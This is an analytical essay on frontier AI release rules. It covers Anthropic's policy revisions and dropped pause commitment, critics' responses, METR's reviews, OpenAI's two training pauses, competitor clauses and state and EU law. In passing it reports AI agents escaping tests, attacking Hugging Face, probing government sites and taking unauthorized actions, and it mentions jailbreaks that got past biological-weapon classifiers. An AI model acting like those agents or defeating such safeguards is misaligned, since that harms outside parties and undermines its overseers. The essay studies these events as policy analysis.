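Anthropic had the most trouble with the research threshold. Version 3.0 had referred to squeezing two years of AI progress into one, and readers asked whether that meant doubling the rate of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant the rate of progress, which is a much higher threshold. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If AI tools doubled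 the pace of work on algorithms and nothing else changed, the gain would be 27-fold, which is only a year and a half of normal progress. The tools would have to triple the normal pace of that work to reach 81-fold.

In July Anthropic revised the definition again. If AI tools only keep AI progress at its old speed when it would otherwise have slowed down, that does not count as crossing the threshold, however much the tools contribute. Anthropic wants to catch the point at which progress starts to feed on itself, which it acknowledged had "proven difficult to operationalize".

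Before the July version, all staff with regular clearance also received the full text of the reports. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and everyone else with that clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. In return, it must now disclose whenever it removes something from the public version.

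### Three kinds of reason

| Revision | Main change | Reason Anthropic gave | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Arguments in place of fixed tests; assessments every six months instead of three | Tests went out of date, and short deadlines made them worse | Rigidity cost |
| October 2024 | Sixfold margin dropped; self-copying no longer triggers safeguards | Nobody could measure the margin, and the ability seemed less dangerous than before | Surprise |
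| March 2025 | New thresholds; no promise to define the next level in advance | Abilities do not arrive in levels | Surprise |
| May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the security standard | Stopping them would hardly reduce the risk in question | Rigidity cost |
| February 2026 | Commitment to pause alone removed | Rivals would carry on, thresholds were ambiguous and the highest safeguards were out of reach | Competition, surprise and rigidity cost |
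| April and July 2026 | Research threshold clarified, then revised | The definition did not fit cases that came up in discussion | Surprise |

Competition appears only once, but it did the most to change the policy. Williams and Freund call it the company's main justification for Version 3.0. It was also the least surprising. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed such policies in 2023, it asked what would happen if cautious companies slowed down and careless ones did not. Anthropic also foresaw this problem and hoped it would not arise, and its original policy included an emergency exception for an extreme case.

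The ambiguity of the thresholds is closer to a real unforeseen contingency. Anthropic knew that it might misjudge where to set a threshold, but it doesn't seem to have considered that it might be unable to tell whether a model had reached one.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives a much franker account of the change than the company did. He objects to people treating the policy as a way of "binding ourselves to the mast", though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

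1. The next thresholds would have required safeguards that Anthropic could not build in time. People understood the policy to mean that the company would have to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. The research organisation RAND has called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".
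2. Anthropic could therefore have complied only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be much the same.
3. Pausing alone would not have made the world safer. Some companies close behind would have seen it as an opportunity.
4. It would not have alarmed governments either. Between the point where a company can no longer show that a risk is low and the point where it can convince others that the risk is high, there is a wide "grey zone". A company that paused in this zone would look as if it were crying wolf.
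5. The people who had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold knew all this. Saying yes could have badly damaged the company for little visible benefit, so they were under enormous pressure to say no.

Biological weapons illustrate the fourth step. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Long studies don't settle the matter, because the company has more powerful models by the time they finish. A rule to stop unless a model is shown to be safe differs from a rule to carry on unless it is shown to be dangerous only when the evidence is inconclusive. In that case, the first rule requires the company to stop and the second lets it carry on. Anthropic had adopted the first rule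 and expected governments and rivals to follow the second.

The fifth step is the most valuable to anyone designing a release rule, because Karnofsky describes pressure he felt himself. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. A heavier penalty makes it more tempting to deny that its conditions have been met. John's savers couldn't do this because the bank counted their deposits, but at Anthropic the people who judged whether the threshold had been met worked for the company that would have had to pause.

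Anthropic could have addressed that problem by lightening the penalty, which it did, or by letting somebody else judge the threshold. Karnofsky favoured outside review but did not want to require it yet, except for extremely capable models. He pointed out that few qualified reviewers are free of ties to Anthropic's staff, and that the company would have little recourse against an unfair one. Those difficulties are real, but they are reasons to find better reviewers, and they don't show that lightening the penalty was the better solution.

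His third step is the hardest to check. Karnofsky says that some companies would clearly welcome a rival's pause, but prefers not to name them. He also thinks that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances. He has described possible ones in a private document, but has very little confidence that he could define them well enough for a commitment. He therefore expects an important event that he can't describe in advance, which is the difficulty that Al-Najjar and his colleagues modelled. Anthropic deals with this by leaving the decision about pausing to discretion.

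### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one clear success. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without a very similar policy. The main defence is a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Researchers made them a priority largely because the policy required protection against jailbreaks.

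Besides the work of inventing the classifiers, engineers had to build them into the live product and keep their running costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners who sold access to the models used the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked because everyone knew that this was a public goal backed by the leadership, and that anyone who endangered it would meet resistance. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

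Karnofsky thinks the policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to hire more people and to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. But he worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks the company would probably have met that lower standard without the new limits.

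Karnofsky concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. When staff turned to preparing for ASL-4, the urgency had gone, because they could choose only between long shots and gradual improvements that would never be enough. He suggests that a runner gets a better time by trying to beat a personal record than by trying to beat the world record. This explains why Anthropic replaced its remote goals with nearer ones, but not why it also had to remove the consequence of missing them, since a company could commit to pausing if it missed an achievable goal. Karnofsky answers that embarrassment, annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews are a strong enough incentive, and that a goal that sounded good when the company set it may later look like a waste of effort.

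The success with jailbreaks is also open to question. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in comments on Karnofsky's post that about ten hours' work would defeat any current model's safeguards, a minor inconvenience for someone serious about building a weapon. His example involved a chemical weapon, which these protections did not cover. The team behind that test replied that it later got past the biological filters too, with perhaps 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic then fixed the weakness. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months without its noticing, according to the blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The old policy got the company to build the classifiers but did not ensure that they covered everything.

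### What employees told other people

Habryka mainly objects to what people at Anthropic said before the change. He recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. When he accused Anthropic of breaking a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, they answered that the Responsible Scaling Policy was the explicit commitment and that he should hold them to its thresholds. He therefore regards the change as a meaningful breach of promise.

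Habryka also says he repeatedly told employees that no company could protect its models from state-backed hackers without drastic measures, but they dismissed this and told him to defer to their security chief. People outside the company then planned on the assumption that Anthropic would succeed. Some argued, for example, that America had to build powerful AI before China did, and when Habryka objected that China would simply steal it, they cited Anthropic's commitment. One commenter who knew the field of AI security had never heard anyone in it rely on the policy this way. Habryka answered that he meant people without a security background, who could not judge for themselves.

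Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier remarks Habryka had quoted, replied that he had been answering a claim that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He had pointed out that it did, and he considered whether the company might later change the policy a separate question. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, amends its privacy policy a week later, and then shares them.

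Habryka has the stronger argument. Hubinger may have described the text accurately, but someone who asks whether a company will stop wants to know what it will do. Karnofsky's record is more consistent, since he had written about escape clauses from the start and never presented a voluntary pause as the main goal. That makes it harder to accuse him of changing his mind, but it also means one of the policy's designers understood it quite differently from the employees explaining it to outsiders.

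Williams and Freund of GovAI also criticise Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the commitment was binding, but they came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They describe three choices. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used its exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding very little to the risk. The third choice, which they prefer, was to drop the commitment openly and offer something else. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought less was lost by dropping the commitment.

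They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but there probably won't be one if Anthropic admits in a Risk Report that the risk is high and defends the release anyway. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. They add that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

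The writer Zvi Mowshowitz judges Anthropic's trustworthiness by its whole record. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost but finds other decisions deeply disappointing. He reports an exchange from October 2026 in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitment in a list of nine complaints. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility and answered with his own list, including strict biological safeguards, support for a Californian safety law and a delay to a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly. But Anthropic chose each of them when the occasion arose, so they are evidence that it sometimes uses its discretion well, but little evidence of whether it will keep a promise that has become inconvenient.

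### Learning or lapse?

Anthropic's critics have the same difficulty as an observer of Amador and colleagues' savers, who can't tell whether the savers spend out of bias or need. A company might drop the commitment because it had discovered that pausing alone was useless, or because it no longer wanted to accept the disadvantages of pausing. Telling which happened requires evidence other than the revision itself.

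The timing of the change is evidence both for and against calling it a lapse. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold. On the other hand, Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, and argued that a change at the last possible moment would send a much worse signal to other companies. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although by its own account the policy did not yet require one.

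Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned that capability tests can leave a risk unresolved for months and that a distant goal does little to motivate staff. Those lessons support better tests and nearer goals, but the case for giving up the pause rests more on competitors and the lack of regulation. Karnofsky himself says that the political outlook was not recent news. Anthropic may have underestimated a pressure it knew about, as John's savers did. If so, it did learn something, but commitment devices are supposed to make that kind of learning unnecessary.

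A company that is learning should sometimes find that its rule was too loose. Anthropic has tightened several requirements since February, including those on the trust's powers over outside review and on disclosing redactions. These changes all concern who examines the company's risks and what it tells them. None restores a condition under which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its rivals do. In Version 3.4, Anthropic noted that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful developers continued, had not yet arisen. It therefore removed its commitment to stop before that commitment had been tested.

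The smaller revisions look like learning, though the timing of the exception for insiders is suspicious. The removal of the pause looks more like the withdrawal of an overambitious promise once Anthropic saw what keeping it would require. Internal records from 2025 could change that assessment, particularly if they showed that staff asked for the rewrite before any model had come near the thresholds. Anthropic's response when it misses a goal on its Roadmap will also be informative, because it has promised to try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it. By April 2026 it had met two goals, but one was only to launch some research projects and the other was to complete an internal report.

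### Outside reviews of the replacement

Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome conclusion no longer obliged it to pause. The Risk Reports offer a way to check this prediction. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits that he was wrong to doubt them and finds that they disclose more than the policy requires. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was published in August and ran to 186 pages. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" and disclosed the gap in its classifiers.

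Candour about particular facts doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version.

In October METR reviewed the second report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made METR think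 that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on disclosure instead of a duty to stop. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve, and the reports may not show it. The review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. So an outside critic could at least say publicly that the company's argument fell short.

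Karnofsky's prediction faced a more direct test in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it called a figure above 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

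The public statement wasn't false, but it would have sounded firmer to readers than Anthropic's own view was. The company no longer faced the threat of a general pause. It still had reasons to stay below the policy's main research threshold, since crossing it can make outside review compulsory and trigger the remaining conditional commitments. Removing the heaviest penalty may have reduced the pressure that Karnofsky described, but Anthropic still seems to have been tempted to describe a borderline case in the more comfortable way.

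METR had far more access for its November work than in October, including to a large amount of unpublished data. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

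Amodei had promised in September that Anthropic would unilaterally commit to giving evaluators such as METR continuing access much like an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR can tell the public when it thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold, but it cannot make the company stop.

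## Competitors, regulators and others affected by AI release rules

METR can't make Anthropic stop a release, and neither can most of the people who would be harmed if the company misjudged a risk. A release rule restrains a company's later managers, but only until they amend it. Under OpenAI's release rule, the *Preparedness Framework*, internal advisers recommend safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject their recommendations.

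A strict rule can slow the daily work of a company's staff and interrupt harmless work by its customers. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that new security standards had seriously delayed its research, and estimated that its monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its new model, Astra, might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and halt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

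A rule that is too loose can harm people outside the company that follows it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face reported that the intruders had reached five customer datasets. Its customers had no say in OpenAI's precautions.

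### What companies promise about their rivals

Competitors gain when a company restrains only itself, so several release rules contain a competitor clause, which makes a commitment depend on rivals' actions. METR's 2023 proposal allowed a company to exceed its own limits if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous, had tried every other way to prevent the danger, and expected that continuing would reduce the risk. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that going further was not safe. It would also have to say that it would welcome immediate regulation to stop everyone, including itself.

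A company that has just told the government its work is unsafe can expect government scrutiny, so having to make that declaration should deter it from using the exception just to save a few weeks.

If Anthropic decides to proceed despite a high risk, largely because rivals' models make the risk unavoidable, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and list what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

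An appendix to the policy adds three promises about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
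- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but had not crossed that threshold would not trigger either promise to delay. A company with a six-month lead has promised to delay for at most about six months. A single careless competitor cancels the promise to match the others. If each of five competitors had an independent 80 per cent chance of taking strong precautions, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

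The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but admits it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

OpenAI's safeguards apply by default, but the company may loosen them in response to a rival. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had said it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

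Staying more protective than the rival is a weak condition if the rival is reckless. Suppose precautions could be scored out of 100, and every company is at 80 until one drops to 40. OpenAI could then drop to 41, and so could any other company with the same clause. The only obstacle would be the condition about overall risk, which each company assesses for itself. Ten companies might each sincerely decide that their own contribution to that risk was too small to matter.

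Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the vaguest clause of the three. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends some precautions for the whole industry and adds that whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. A competitor can't tell from this how many others would have to act, or which precautions Google DeepMind would take alone.

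### Two companies and a pause

A small example shows what a competitor clause can achieve. Alder and Birch are two companies whose next models may be dangerous. If both carry on, each earns 10. If both pause, each earns 8. If only one carries on, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. The chance of a disaster is 10 per cent if both carry on, 8 per cent if one does and 2 per cent if neither does. A disaster would cost each company 100 and everyone else 1,000.

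The table shows the results of three rules that Alder might announce, once Birch has made its best reply. The companies' results include their expected losses from a disaster.

| Alder's rule | What Birch does | Result for Alder | Result for Birch | Expected loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Carries on, and so does Alder | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pause whatever Birch does | Carries on | −6 | 7 | 80 |
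| Pause only if Birch pauses | Pauses | 6 | 6 | 20 |

Without a commitment, each company does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. If Alder pauses unconditionally, Birch can carry on without competition from Alder. If Alder instead commits to pausing only if Birch does, Birch gets 6 by pausing and 0 by carrying on, so it does better to pause.

The unconditional pause is bad for Alder but good for the public, whose expected loss falls by 20. This result depends on the chance of a disaster being 8 per cent when Alder pauses. If Birch were the more careless company and Alder's absence let it set the pace, that chance might rise to 12 per cent, and the pause would hurt the public too. Anthropic says it fears this situation. That fear rests on a claim about how much danger each company adds, and a company's commercial losses from pausing are not evidence for that claim.

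Alder's conditional rule also depends on Alder being able to see what Birch is doing. Birch could pretend to pause and secretly carry on, which would get it 7 if Alder never found out, compared with 6 for keeping its word. Birch will pause only if there is at least a one-in-seven chance that Alder will catch it cheating in time for Alder to resume its own work. If undetected cheating were worth 12 instead of 7, that chance would have to be at least one half.

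False alarms can also end cooperation. If Alder wrongly decides that Birch is cheating, Alder carries on while Birch pauses, and Birch ends up with −6. With the original numbers and a 50 per cent chance of detecting real cheating, Birch would stop cooperating once the chance of a false accusation exceeded about 21 per cent.

Alder needs to know about Birch's training runs and internal use of models, because a company can get far ahead before it releases anything. Birch needs the same information about Alder, and some reason to believe that Alder will stop when it says it will. Even then, if each company waits for strong evidence that the other has paused, both can carry on indefinitely without breaking a promise. They could avoid this by agreeing on a date to pause, or by each pausing first and resuming only on evidence that the other had not.

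In the summer of 2026, outsiders could not tell which AI companies had paused training. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had suspended some training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after incidents it disclosed in July, and had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Until then, a rival that had promised to pause if Anthropic did would have had no public evidence that Anthropic had paused.

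OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on successive thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). To help define the thresholds, OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. If its rivals did the same, each developer could see roughly how far the others had progressed. But perplexity would not show whether a rival's safeguards worked or whether the rival had really stopped.

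### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered part of what happened in August. Under the framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Fortune (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause development at that point. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. Axios reported in *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

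OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof, which is how a release rule should work. The company confirmed the finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A standing rule required OpenAI to slow Astra to some extent, but the two-week pause went further. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, and said it had "wanted to take the time necessary" to raise its standards. It suspended reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold afterwards. OpenAI did not attribute the length of the pause or the choice of models to any term of its framework, so managers decided these at the time.

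They had good reason to go beyond the rule. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not triggered the requirement, because Astra, which took no part in the attack, was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. The framework concentrated on how capable a model was, but the immediate problem was that models below the threshold had escaped from a test. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest.

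The second pause depended much more on discretion. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported it on September 26, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1 and explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but it named no threshold or test, which left OpenAI to judge its own confidence. OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again.

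| | August pause | September–October pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Possible Critical capability in Astra, and the Hugging Face attack | A research model's access to the internet |
| Part played by a standing rule | Required safeguards while Astra was in development | None that OpenAI named |
| Who decided how long it lasted | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What OpenAI promised | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and a revised Preparedness Framework | Safety documentation before further training, and no live internet access during it |

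During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the detailed risk arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as an aspiration, and the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. A central system could also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

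OpenAI turned decisions it made in an emergency into rules for the next one, much as countries write constitutions after a crisis. The rules cover the dangers that had just appeared, so they will be most useful if the next problem is similar.

The pauses are some evidence that a company can stop alone despite competition. OpenAI stopped twice while its rivals were free to continue, but only for about two weeks each time, to fix faults that it knew how to fix. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment partly because it expected to need safeguards that it might not be able to build for years. No company has yet tried pausing to wait for safeguards like that.

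### What the law adds

California now requires the largest developers to have a written safety framework, New York soon will, and the European Union expects one from companies that sign its code of practice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, a website about AI, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and prohibits materially false or misleading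 statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act would originally have forbidden companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and the legislature later agreed on amendments that replaced the ban with duties much like California's, though companies must report incidents within 72 hours. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in requiring companies to stop when a model is too risky. Signing it is voluntary, but gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory. Signatories must set their own limit in advance on the risk they will accept from their most advanced models. If a model exceeds that limit, they must reduce the risk before proceeding, which can mean delaying its release or withdrawing it.

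| Law | Can a company rewrite its own framework? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Yes, if it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Yes, under similar conditions | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| AI Act and code of practice, EU | Yes, but it must send the new version and its reasons to the EU's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

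All three laws make it harder for a company to ignore its framework than to change it. If Anthropic had made its original pause commitment in a framework under SB 53, it could have lawfully removed the commitment by publishing the new version with an explanation. Anthropic did publish an explanation, though no law required one.

A company can also keep its boldest promises out of the document that the state enforces. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for legal purposes, applies "relevant parts" of its separate Preparedness Framework, which also includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Companies have ordinary legal reasons to separate these documents, since each statute has its own definitions. But a company that later drops a voluntary promise may not need to change its legal document.

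The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The maximum European penalty is substantial, at 11 days' revenue, and the European Commission can also restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach as an answer to a dilemma about evidence. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may come to serious harm. So California lets companies choose their own precautions and requires them to reveal enough for the state to check. This is sensible while nobody knows which precautions work, but it leaves the state to learn about a bad rule mainly from the company that wrote it.

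### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The case will test whether older laws can enforce a company's safety promises. According to Xinhua, the state relies on public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had produced since the hack.

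The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted only the roughly 53 incidents that OpenAI allegedly left out, the two would owe about $265,000 in total. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled. If a court did that here and found that a million people were misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged practices.

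California wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works. Such an order could matter more than any payment, because OpenAI could not amend it as it can amend its own framework. The case may also depend on what the company should have foreseen. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". If the court agrees, companies will have a reason to look harder for gaps in their rules.

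AI developers may have a reason to promise less. If a specific public promise can become evidence of deception, a cautious lawyer will recommend a vague one. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a description of their approach, but a company can meet that requirement without committing itself to much.

### Rules for everyone

Supporters of voluntary release rules have always hoped that governments would turn them into law. That would solve Alder's problem, since a regulator could inspect both companies and penalise whichever carried on. Anthropic now recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

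Companies wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, and California then required the largest companies to publish and follow theirs. Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar measures. The promise to stop has mostly not become law. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, according to Condon, but in September President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Britain's AI Security Institute is developing best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to impose requirements.

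Critics object that leading companies support regulation to hold back their rivals. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. The accusation fits Seip's view that people in politics only ever try to bind others. A company that already meets a standard loses little when the standard becomes compulsory. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 0.1 per cent at one that earns $20 billion.

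The objection is weak against SB 53, because the law's heaviest duties don't apply to small companies but do apply to the firms accused of wanting them. It is stronger against rules that haven't been written yet. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and has backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. It also wants to develop industry standards with other leading developers. If those standards become law, companies that didn't help develop them may have to adopt methods that suit the companies that did.

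Most people who understand the technology work for AI companies or may do so later, so regulators can't easily avoid relying on them for advice. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives reports of safety incidents, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that their advice was biased, but they make it more important that smaller developers, customers and independent researchers can comment on a standard before it becomes law.

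A company's motive for proposing a law doesn't settle whether the law is good, just as the motives behind a constitution don't settle whether the constitution is good. The large American states accepted limits on themselves to get a stronger union, and OpenAI may sincerely want limits that also slow its competitors. A better test is whether the law would have stopped its sponsor when the sponsor had much to lose by stopping. OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds leaves open where the first threshold would be and how a company would pass it, so nobody can yet tell whether it would have stopped Astra.
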